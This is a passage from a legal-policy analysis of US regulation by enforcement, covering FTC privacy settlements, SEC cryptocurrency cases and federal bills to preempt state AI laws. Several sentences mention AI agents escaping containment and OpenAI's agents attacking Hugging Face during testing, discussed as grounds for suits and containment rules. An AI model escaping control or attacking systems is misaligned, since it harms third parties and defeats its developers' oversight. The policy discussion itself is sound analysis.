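Over the next fifteen years the FTC settled nearly all of its privacy cases, so courts rarely ruled on them. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argue that the settlements still worked like common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, because companies relied on them. The FTC began by pursuing broken promises like those of GeoCities, and gradually required some basic protections even where a company had not promised them. Solove and Hartzog call the result the broadest and most influential force regulating information privacy in the United States.

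Critics reply that influence isn't enough to make something law. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law” of Data Security* contends that more than 50 data security complaints and settlements do not amount to common law in the usual legal sense. A settlement has no judge's reasoning behind it, and the company may have accepted the terms only because fighting would have cost more. *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, which concerns the agency's competition cases, adds that settlements do not help the public tell lawful from unlawful conduct, and that the FTC generally does not consider itself bound by them.

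*The Scope and Potential of FTC Data Protection* (Hartzog and Solove, 2014) defends the agency, arguing that it had mostly pursued the worst offenders and enforced standards already common in the industry. A careful company would therefore rarely have been surprised. Szoka (2014), a critic of the FTC's approach, notes that the agency had abandoned general rulemaking after the restrictions of 1980, which left it with few other options.

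The defenders are right that companies changed their behaviour because of the settlements. But the critics are right that a company can't rely on a settlement to learn the minimum it must do. An order may require more than the law does, because the company that signed it was trying to end an investigation. A competitor that copies the order may spend money on precautions that no court would have required.

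State attorneys general made privacy rules in a similar way. *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (Citron, 2016) describes their offices as laboratories of privacy enforcement that could often act faster than federal agencies because they faced fewer political constraints. The attorneys general extended privacy protection to areas such as intimate images and young people's data. Some declined to join FTC settlements because they wanted stronger terms, according to *There's another sheriff in town*, an article on Citron's research.

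States could also reach many companies at once by choosing the right target. In 2012 California's attorney general persuaded Apple, Google and four other companies that ran app stores to let people read an app's privacy policy before downloading it. The agreement was not legally binding, but app developers across the country depended on those stores. Dishman (2021), in *Settling Data Protection Law*, observes that FTC settlements often require companies to change how they are organised, and that these changes become unofficial regulations by shaping business practice nationwide.

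### Wyndham and LabMD

Two companies eventually refused to settle and challenged the FTC's authority over data security. One was the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment information from more than 619,000 customers, which led to over $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC sued in 2012, alleging that Wyndham's weak security was an unfair practice. Wyndham argued that Section 5 did not cover cybersecurity and that the agency had never given it fair notice of what the law required.

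In August 2015 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled for the FTC on both points. Wyndham had argued that, on the agency's theory, the FTC could sue a supermarket for failing to sweep up banana peels. The judges replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if it left so many peels on the floor that 619,000 customers fell. They also held that Wyndham was entitled to notice that its conduct might violate the statute, which requires weighing costs and benefits, but not to a detailed list of security measures.

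The court thought the FTC's earlier complaints could have helped Wyndham understand what the agency considered unfair. But it agreed with Wyndham that the settlement orders were of little use, because the companies that signed them admitted nothing and the terms mostly concerned their future conduct. This partly supports the critics, since the orders are a large part of what Solove and Hartzog compare to common law. The ruling came before any trial, and Wyndham settled four months later.

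LabMD, a small medical testing company, won its appeal against the FTC, but too late to save its business. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, exposing a file with personal information about 9,300 patients. The FTC brought a case in 2013, and LabMD stopped running its laboratory the next year, blaming the agency. An FTC administrative judge dismissed the case, but the commissioners reversed him and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonable" security programme.

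In June 2018 the appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair, but objected that the order did not tell the company to stop doing anything in particular. If the FTC later accused LabMD of breaking the order, a court would have to decide after the fact what counted as reasonable security, and experts on each side would probably disagree.

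The decision left the FTC able to bring data-security cases but led it to require specific measures in its orders, such as encryption, staff training and limits on who could see sensitive data. Companies had been signing orders with vaguer wording for years, but no appeals court examined that wording until LabMD, which kept fighting after it had stopped operating, challenged it.

### Why Congress acted quickly only once

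As of early December 2026, 28 years after the GeoCities case, Congress does not appear to have passed a general privacy law. It has passed laws for particular kinds of data, and about twenty states have adopted broader laws. Congress probably came closest in 2022, when a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The bill's supporters could not resolve disputes over whether it should override stronger state laws, especially California's, and how far individuals should be able to sue.

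Section 230 avoided most of these disputes. It removed a liability that online services had only just acquired, and it required no new agency or budget. Members of both parties could see that it was foolish to punish Prodigy for trying to keep its service decent. The immunity would most hurt future victims like Zeran, who had no organisation to speak for them in 1995. A privacy law, by contrast, has to impose duties on thousands of businesses, many of which earn money from personal data and have lobbyists.

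Enforcement may also have reduced the pressure for a privacy law. FTC settlements bound one company at a time and let its competitors adapt gradually. Businesses could tolerate that system, and politicians could cite it as proof that somebody was protecting the public. The Prodigy ruling, by contrast, threatened every service that moderated posts, and only a higher court or a legislature could remove the threat.

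Children's privacy was an exception. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October 1998, two months after the FTC announced the GeoCities settlement, and the agency then amended its order to fit the new law. Work on the bill was already under way when the settlement was announced, so the settlement could not have been the law's main cause. But the bill was narrow, covering only children, and it passed as part of a larger bill, much as Section 230 had.

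So far, AI regulation has developed more like privacy law than like the law on users' posts. Enforcers are relying on consumer-protection suits and settlements, and Congress has acted mainly on narrow problems such as fake intimate images. OpenAI could raise LabMD's objection if a court orders it to adopt safety "guardrails" without defining them. The Prodigy problem could also recur if courts punish developers that monitor their models and disclose failures while more secretive competitors escape. Congress would probably find it harder to agree on a quick correction than it did in 1995, because AI companies are already lobbying over the rules. Section 230 also fits chatbots poorly, because a chatbot's replies, like an agent's attacks, come from the developer's own system, whereas Prodigy carried other people's words.

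## Cryptocurrency

The FTC's privacy settlements never led to a general privacy law. Cryptocurrency companies also spent years under case-by-case enforcement, but they responded by campaigning for legislation, and Congress has passed part of what they wanted.

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that a network of computers tracks on a shared ledger, so no bank has to record who owns it. Many startups have raised money by selling tokens to the public. From 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees stocks and other investments, argued that many of these sales were illegal because the sellers had not registered them. It made that argument mostly in lawsuits and settlements. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the agency dropped several of its largest cases and began writing rules. Oregon took up one of the dropped cases.

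### When a token is a security

A company that sells securities must register the sale with the SEC and tell buyers about its finances and risks, unless an exemption applies. A platform where people trade securities generally has to register too. These duties apply even if nobody lied, so a startup that believes its token is not a security can still break the law by selling it.

The legal definition of a security includes stocks, bonds and a vaguer category, the "investment contract". The Supreme Court explained that term in *S. E. C. v. Howey Co*, a 1946 case about Florida orange groves. The Howey Company planted about 500 acres of citrus a year, kept half and sold the rest to the public. A sister company offered to tend the buyers' trees and sell the fruit. Most buyers lived far away and knew nothing about farming, so the Court treated them as investors in a fruit business.

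Lawyers usually divide the Howey test into four parts. Suppose a startup sells 20 million tokens at 50 cents each to build a network where people will rent out spare disk space to customers, who will pay with the tokens.

1. **An investment of money.** Buyers pay the startup $10 million, so the sale meets this part. It probably would not if the startup gave the tokens away.
2. **A common enterprise.** The startup pools the money to build one network, and all the tokens gain or lose value together.
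3. **An expectation of profit.** The sale meets this part if the startup advertises that the price will rise when the network opens. Someone who buys $20 of tokens to store holiday photos wants storage, not profit.
4. **Profit from other people's efforts.** The network doesn't exist yet, so the tokens' value depends on the startup's engineers.

The first sale is therefore probably an investment contract. Five years later, the network may run without the startup, so a new sale of the same token could fail the fourth part. The original definition, quoted in the Justice Department's *SEC v. Edwards* brief, required profits to come "solely" from others' efforts, but courts now ask whether those efforts are the ones that really matter.

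A buyer's resale of the token to a stranger on an exchange is harder to classify under Howey. The 1946 opinion did not address such resales because Howey's customers had all dealt with the company or its affiliate.

### Ripple and Terraform

The SEC first applied the test to tokens in a 2017 report on an organisation called The DAO. Over the following years it applied the test mostly through enforcement actions, according to *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller agency that oversees futures markets. Some of the SEC's own commissioners criticised this approach as regulation by enforcement.

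In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple Labs over its sales of a token called XRP. On July 13, 2023, Judge Analisa Torres, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled partly for each side. She held that Ripple's direct sales of about $729 million of XRP to hedge funds and other institutions were unregistered sales of securities, because the buyers knew they were funding Ripple and expected its work to raise the price. Ripple had sold about $758 million more on exchanges, and she held that those sales did not involve securities because buyers could not tell whether they were paying Ripple or another seller.

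Eighteen days later Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, rejected that distinction when he refused to dismiss the SEC's case against Terraform Labs. The SEC had sued over tokens including TerraUSD, a stablecoin (a token designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar). TerraUSD and its sister token Luna had collapsed in May 2022, wiping out about $40 billion. Rakoff reasoned that the Howey test does not depend on how someone bought the token, and that Terraform had allegedly encouraged every buyer to expect profits from its work.

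Rakoff had the better argument on tokens that a company promotes to the general public. Someone who reads a company's promises and buys its token on an exchange relies on its engineers as much as a hedge fund does. Torres's ruling also left professional investors with more protection than ordinary ones. But she ruled on evidence that the two sides had gathered over more than two years, while Rakoff was still assuming that the SEC's allegations were true. That December, he reached his earlier conclusion again, based on the evidence.

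A company selling tokens in late 2023 could therefore get a different ruling depending on which Manhattan judge heard its case, and no appeals court resolved the conflict. A jury found Terraform liable for fraud in April 2024, and the company, by then bankrupt, settled for about $4.5 billion. A judge ordered Ripple to pay $125 million and to obey the registration rules in future. Both sides appealed, then dropped their appeals in August 2025.

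The SEC's March 2026 interpretation classifies XRP as a "digital commodity" that is not itself a security. It classifies LBRY Credits the same way, although LBRY, the small company behind that token, lost to the SEC in court in 2022 and announced the next year that it was shutting down. The interpretation can be reconciled with the SEC's position in that case because the agency now separates a token from the promises made when someone sells it. A company can still violate securities law by selling a commodity together with a promise of profits.

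### Coinbase

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, asked the SEC in July 2022 to write rules explaining which tokens were securities and how a trading platform could register. In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase for operating without registering as an exchange, broker and clearing agency. It did not accuse the company of stealing from customers or lying to them. In March 2024 a Manhattan judge let most of the case proceed.

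The SEC had meanwhile refused the request for rules, and Coinbase challenged the refusal in the Third Circuit federal appeals court. On January 13, 2025, the court held that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal. It ordered the agency to give better reasons but did not order it to write rules. Judge Stephanos Bibas added in a separate opinion that suing companies without first telling them how to comply raised constitutional concerns about fair notice.

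That decision lets companies make an agency defend its choice to bring cases instead of writing rules, but it does little more. Agencies generally have wide freedom to make that choice, and the SEC could have met the court's order with a fuller written explanation. The change of administration a week later mattered far more. On February 27, 2025, the SEC agreed to dismiss its suit against Coinbase permanently, without a fine. The agency said it wanted to reform its approach and was not judging the strength of its case. Like the FTC's reversal in *Rytr*, the dismissal followed an election and left the legal question unanswered.

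### The states

New York chose to regulate cryptocurrency companies in advance. In June 2015 its Department of Financial Services began requiring a licence, known as the BitLicense, for businesses that hold, exchange or issue virtual currency for customers in the state. Licensed companies must keep enough capital, protect customers' assets, guard against hackers and money laundering, and let the department inspect them. The rule is still in force after more than eleven years, and it applies to every covered business that serves New Yorkers without the state having to sue each one first.

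The states and the SEC worked together against BlockFi, which took deposits of cryptocurrency, lent them out and paid customers interest. New Jersey and several other states took action against its interest accounts in 2021. In February 2022 BlockFi agreed to pay $100 million, half to the SEC and half to the states. The SEC found that BlockFi had sold unregistered securities and overstated how much collateral backed its loans. BlockFi agreed to stop opening these accounts for Americans, but existing customers could keep theirs.

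The settlement bound only BlockFi, but other lenders could expect regulators to treat similar accounts as securities. BlockFi went bankrupt in November 2022, nine months after the settlement. The SEC later gave up its claim to the $30 million BlockFi still owed it so that more money could go to customers.

Cooperation ended when the SEC withdrew. On April 18, 2025, seven weeks after the SEC's case against Coinbase was dismissed, Dan Rayfield, the Oregon attorney general who later sued OpenAI, sued the exchange under his state's securities law. He accused it of selling unregistered securities and said states had to fill the gap left by federal regulators. Oregon has only about 1% of the country's population, but it could bring claims similar to the SEC's because it was enforcing its own statute and the dismissal did not bind it.

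As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Coinbase broke Oregon's law. An Oregon judge may find the SEC's new interpretation persuasive but is not bound by it when interpreting a state statute.

### The law Congress passed and the one it hasn't

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025, regulates stablecoins used for payments. Issuers need approval from a regulator and must hold at least one dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens. They must publish their reserves monthly and cannot pay interest to holders. States can supervise smaller issuers if state rules are similar enough to the federal ones. Under the act, approved payment stablecoins are not securities, so courts no longer need to apply the Howey test to them. The act takes effect by January 18, 2027.

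An early Senate vote to begin considering the bill failed 48–49, short of the 60 votes needed, because Democrats were worried about the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, according to American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out*. Some of those Democrats later supported an amended version.

A second bill, the Clarity Act, would determine who regulates tokens and the exchanges that trade them. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes a bill of more than 600 pages that would split oversight between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC most of the power. Critics saw this as a way to escape the tougher regulator, which industry executives denied.

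The House passed its version of the CLARITY Act by 294 to 134 in 2025, with 78 Democrats in favour, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Could Help Crypto Firms Meet U.S. Anti-Money-Laundering Rules* (2026). In the Senate, the bill met objections from banks, which said it would let cryptocurrency companies compete for their deposits by offering rewards on stablecoins (Long, 2026). Democrats thought its ethics rules were too weak, according to Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns*. A motion to take up the bill, which again needed 60 votes, failed by 49 to 50 on September 15, 2026.

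As of early December 2026, the Clarity Act has not become law, and its current text expires when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In a joint study, DefiLlama Research and the exchange Bybit call passage before then possible but unlikely, according to Bulusu (2026), in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*. Cryptocurrency executive Joseph Chalom expects no progress until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026).

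The SEC is trying to fill the gap itself with a set of rules called Regulation Crypto Assets, which it proposed on August 18, 2026. One exemption from registration would let a startup raise up to $5 million over four years, and another would allow up to $75 million in twelve months. An issuer that had finished or permanently stopped the work it promised buyers could also declare that its investment contract had ended. The storage startup above could then address the fourth part of the Howey test by filing a form when its network is complete, though the SEC could still challenge the declaration.

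The proposal would also take away much of the states' power to require registration, though they could still prosecute fraud, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026). This would make it harder to bring future cases like Oregon's, which is mainly about registration.

In November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen urged the SEC to withdraw two of its cryptocurrency measures, warning of loopholes and weaker investor protection (Ishtiaque, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*, 2026). A later commission could replace even a final rule. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has acknowledged this problem, saying that Congress must provide a lasting framework (EconoTimes, *SEC Sets Oct. 20 Deadline for Comments on Crypto Offering Plan*, 2026).

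### Did enforcement drive companies abroad?

Some companies did leave the United States. Bittrex, a Seattle-based exchange, announced in March 2023 that it would close its American business, and the SEC sued it the next month. Nexo, which offered interest accounts like BlockFi's, began leaving in December 2022 after talks with regulators failed. It announced its return in April 2025, soon after the SEC scaled back enforcement. Nexo is useful evidence because it left when enforcement was stricter and decided to return after it eased.

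The investment firm Electric Capital estimates that the American share of cryptocurrency developers also fell, from nearly 40% in 2015 to about 20% in 2024. But the decline began before the SEC brought its first big token cases, and the share would have fallen anyway as programmers in Asia and elsewhere took up the technology. Electric Capital invests in cryptocurrency companies, so it has an interest in the debate.

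Many of the best-known foreign companies had never been based in the United States. Terraform was based in Singapore, and FTX began in Hong Kong before moving to the Bahamas. Coinbase opened an exchange in Bermuda in 2023 but kept its main business in the United States.

Strict rules can drive companies away even when they are clear, so case-by-case enforcement is not the only cause of departures. Several companies, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving New York in 2015 because of the BitLicense, a written rule that applied to everyone. They objected to its cost and demands, not to uncertainty about whether it applied to them. The evidence shows that enforcement made some companies leave or avoid American customers, but not that it moved a large part of the industry abroad. If a departing company was offering a dangerous product, its departure may have been a benefit.

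### Did it protect investors?

FTX, one of the world's largest exchanges, collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm use customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and he received a 25-year prison sentence.

Supporters of enforcement can point out that FTX's main exchange officially excluded Americans, probably partly because it feared American regulators. Americans had to use a much smaller affiliate. The SEC's approach may therefore have kept many of them off the larger exchange, although the affiliate's customers also lost access to their money.

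The SEC had not sued FTX before the exchange failed. It sued Terraform nine months after that company's tokens collapsed, and Coinbase a year after the market crashed. Punishing fraud may deter others, but it does little for people who have already lost their savings. The SEC settled with BlockFi before the company went bankrupt, and the settlement kept new customers out of its interest accounts but left existing customers exposed to the bankruptcy.

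Better evidence for the SEC is Coinbase's decision in September 2021 to cancel a planned lending product after the agency threatened to sue. Several companies with similar products failed in 2022, and their customers could not withdraw their money. Coinbase might have lent more carefully than they did, but the threat spared its customers that risk at almost no cost to the public.

The FTX group allows a rough comparison between lawsuits and rules set in advance. Japan required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, and FTX's Japanese customers could withdraw their money again in February 2023, long before most other FTX customers were repaid. LedgerX, an American subsidiary supervised by the CFTC, also remained solvent with its customers' money intact. The comparison suggests that requirements to separate customers' money, backed by inspections, protect people better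 than lawsuits over whether a token is a security. But these are only two small businesses, and rules don't prevent every fraud. Bernard Madoff ran his for years from a firm registered with the SEC.

### Did it make the industry want a statute?

This is the best supported of the three claims. Coinbase asked for rules before the SEC sued it, but by then the SEC had been bringing cases against other companies for years. Coinbase and Ripple, while both were fighting the SEC, then became two of the largest donors to Fairshake, a political fund that spent about $130 million with its affiliates on the 2024 elections. The industry had nearly $200 million ready for the 2026 elections, according to Fortune (2026).

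Past enforcement and the prospect of more can lead an industry to want a statute even when no agency is currently suing. The cryptocurrency industry kept campaigning after the SEC had dropped its cases, and NPR's account suggests this was because the rules can change with control of the White House. A company that benefits from one commission's leniency still has reason to want a law that the next commission cannot cancel.

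However, companies also had reasons other than lawsuits to want a law like the Clarity Act. It would give most of the authority to the smaller CFTC and make it easier for them to do business with banks and large investors.

Demand for legislation also did not guarantee its passage. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) notes that record election spending failed to win the Senate vote on the Clarity Act. The bill that passed was about stablecoins, where the main questions were reserves and supervision, and the SEC's fight over tokens mattered less. President Trump's support probably helped the bill more than any single lawsuit did.

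### What carries over to AI

AI developers could face a similar cycle, in which a new administration drops federal cases, states continue with their own and no appeals court settles the law. If so, they may also ask Congress for a single national statute, and the cryptocurrency industry's experience suggests they would get a narrow one first. But most cryptocurrency disputes were about whether a token was a security, which Congress could largely settle by rewriting a definition. AI cases involve suicides, copied books, false advertising and escaped agents, and no single definition would resolve them. FTX offers a more useful lesson for frontier models. Rules that kept customers' money separate worked before anything went wrong, while most of the lawsuits came afterwards. Since fining a developer years later cannot undo a cyberattack, the equivalent for AI would be to require developers to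 contain and monitor a model during testing, with inspectors to check that they do.

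## Federal proposals to override state AI law

Congress can preempt state law, meaning override it with a federal rule. It did this to state libel law with Section 230 in 1996. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to preempt state AI laws, and some Democrats joined them in 2026. As of early December 2026, none of their bills appears to have become law.

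The published bills mainly target statutes written for AI, such as California's SB 53. Preemption bills usually include a savings clause, which preserves named kinds of state law, and these bills would preserve most laws that apply to every kind of business. Oregon's suit against OpenAI would probably survive because it relies on a statute that also covers other businesses, such as car dealers. But the bills might block some of the orders that states want judges to impose on developers.

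### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. It covered laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), but exempted laws that make AI easier to use. Supporters later offered to shorten it to five years. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

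Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, interprets the moratorium as overriding every state AI law that was not generally applicable and replacing those laws with essentially nothing. On that reading, ordinary suits over fraud or defective products could have continued. But the House version protected a general law only if it treated AI the same as other systems that do a similar job. OpenAI could have argued that no other system is comparable to a chatbot that discusses suicide with a teenager, and a judge would have had to rule on that argument.

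Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption that autumn through the defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. Republican governors objected, as *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* recounts, and negotiators left preemption out of the final bill. They do not appear to have published an agreed preemption text, so it is unclear how they would have treated consumer-protection suits.

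### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they burden trade between states. The order cannot cancel those laws itself, because an executive order only directs federal agencies. Trump also directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful answers, and the FTC responded with a proposed policy statement in July 2026.

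Trump also asked his science office to recommend a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflict with his policy, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026). An earlier, leaked draft of the order singled out SB 53, dismissing it as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks.

The Justice Department joined its first such case in April 2026, when it intervened in a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado then replaced the law with one that Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. The federal government may have hastened that change, but Colorado's own politicians and businesses had been fighting over the law since 2024. As of early December 2026, the task force does not appear to have persuaded a court to strike down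 any state AI law. Nor does it appear to have challenged a state's use of its ordinary consumer law.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to back preemption. In return for her support, Trahan got provisions that would require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside auditors.

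The preemption clause in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would bar states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before making a model available, including training it and testing whether it is safe enough to release. The clause would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

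The savings clause keeps three kinds of state authority:

- **General law.** States keep their laws of general applicability and every remedy under the common law.
- **Deployment.** States can regulate what happens once a model is available, including how companies offer and use products built on it.
- **Powers in the act itself.** State attorneys general who opt in can enforce the federal audit rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case must wait.

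Most of the cases against OpenAI would easily survive this clause. The families' claims concern a chatbot already on the market and rest largely on product liability and negligence, which are common law. Oregon and the eight states that sued in October rely mainly on general consumer statutes and complain mostly about the same released product. California and Delaware used charity law, which also applies to hospitals and museums. The copyright cases and the FTC's cases arise under federal law, so a bill that displaces state law would not affect them.

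The draft would make a licensed auditor immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had audited, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Even then, plaintiffs would have to sue in federal court and meet a higher standard of proof than in an ordinary civil case. Victims could not hold an auditor liable for carelessly approving a dangerous model, although the auditor could lose its licence.

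The main dispute over the draft was which state AI laws it would override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another on labelling AI content. Bullock expected courts to find that the draft overrode more than these. He compared it with a federal slaughterhouse law that had overridden California's ban on selling certain pork. The Supreme Court held that the ban, though formally about sales, in effect regulated slaughterhouses. A chatbot law could be overridden for the same reason if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

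In reply, Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* points to the exemption for deployment, which expressly covers products and services built on a model. Most state AI laws regulate those products and services, not the model itself. This is the better reading for a law on how a company offers a chatbot to the public. It is less certain for a law that requires changes before release, where the Future of Privacy Forum also expects the line between development and deployment to be hard to draw. Neither side's argument would much weaken a suit under a general statute, because the savings clause separately protects such suits.

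### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. It would override state laws on three subjects, rather than on AI development generally: developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and other outside assessments of that risk, and incident reports to the government. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts as the laws the bill targets.

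The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also expressly lets states make and enforce rules to protect minors from AI systems, including rules on self-harm content, age checks and parental controls. This would help states that are suing over ChatGPT's effects on teenagers.

In other respects the new clause is riskier for the states. It has no expiry date, and it does not mention common-law remedies. It also bars any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new obligations on developers in the three subjects, while the June draft mentioned only laws and regulations. The broader wording could matter in court. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a federal statute overriding a state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not block a negligence suit. In 2008 it held that a statute overriding state "requirements" on medical devices did block such suits. A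 developer could therefore argue that the FRONTIER Act bars a negligence claim for failing to disclose a catastrophic risk.

The family or state suing would reply that the act protects generally applicable requirements "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". Negligence law fits that description, so this reply should usually succeed. But if the sponsors want to preserve such suits, they could avoid the dispute by restoring the June draft's language on the common law.

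The act would limit the federal government more clearly than it would limit the states. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90. No other federal official could restrict a model on that ground, though the FTC could still sue over deception. This would prevent a repeat of what happened on June 12, 2026. According to Bullock, the Commerce Department used export controls that day to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in effect forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

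### California's nuisance claim under the two bills

California's suit over OpenAI's agents is the hardest case for both bills, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before release.

Under the June draft, testing counts as development, so the deployment exemption doesn't help California. The outcome depends on whether nuisance law "specifically" regulates development, and it doesn't, because it applies equally to a quarry, a nightclub and an AI company. The savings clause protects it as a general law, and ordering a defendant to end a nuisance is an old common-law remedy. OpenAI could borrow Bullock's slaughterhouse comparison and argue that such an order would function as a rule on model testing. California should still win this point, because the pork law in that comparison was about the treatment of pigs, whereas nobody wrote California's nuisance law with AI in mind.

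The FRONTIER Act requires a judge to consider separately each order the state requests. An order to keep test systems off the internet would fall outside the act's three subjects because it concerns containment. An order to report every escape to the state would fall under one of them, incident reporting. OpenAI would call the reporting requirement a new obligation imposed by a state "order". California would reply that the judge was enforcing a general law, and that the order named an AI developer only because one was the defendant. California has the better argument, because general laws would be much less useful if courts could not enforce them with specific orders, but the act's text does not settle the question.

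The act covers outside assessments only when they relate to catastrophic risk, which it defines with the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. California could say that it wants outside monitors to prevent ordinary hacking, but that argument would be awkward because the state's complaint warns of much greater dangers.

| What California might seek | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
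| Isolation of test systems from the internet | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Outside monitoring of tests | Probably allowed | Open to dispute |
| Reports of incidents to the state | Probably allowed | Open to dispute |
| Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Penalties under SB 53, if the state added that claim | Blocked | Probably blocked |

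Even a strong savings clause does not guarantee that a suit can proceed. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a driver's claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, although the federal car-safety statute expressly preserved common-law liability. Regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the suit would have taken away that choice. If the Commerce Department approved several ways of containing a model, OpenAI could similarly argue that a state judge cannot require one of them. Florida would face a similar objection if it persuaded a judge to stop OpenAI's model development after the Secretary of Commerce had decided to let it continue.

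### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By then Republican Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would give AI developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

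The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell how much state law the proposal would override. The wording is especially important for the duty of care. A family could cite a breach of the federal duty as evidence if it were added to state negligence law, but might have no case if it replaced state law and only the government could enforce it.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress when Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that outside evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, but the company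 called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Until it does, it is unclear which state suits the bill would affect.

House plans in November instead kept state laws that are stronger than the federal one. Such a federal minimum would not affect the suits against OpenAI, but it would give developers much less of the uniformity they want.

### The arguments over preemption

Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May 2025 to oppose the moratorium. They argued that states had responded to real harms, such as sexually explicit deepfakes, while Congress offered nothing to replace the laws the moratorium would suspend. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote again that November to oppose adding preemption to the defence bill.

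That argument was very strong against the moratorium, but it is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the state rules it removes with federal ones. It still has some force because the act's ban on state rules has no delayed start, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety plans. A sentence added to the bill could close this gap. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

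A longer-term objection is that Congress might pass a law suited to 2026 and then leave it alone for decades, as it has largely done with Section 230. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. The draft's three-year limit partly addressed this concern, since supporters would have had to return to Congress and defend the results. The FRONTIER Act dropped that limit for its preemption clause, but it would also override a narrower set of laws.

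The sponsors reply that frontier models are a national matter. Their June draft cites the economic importance of model development and competition with other countries as reasons for uniform federal oversight. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* describes the later bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The differences among the existing frontier laws are fairly small. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, so a company that reports those incidents within 72 hours meets all three deadlines.

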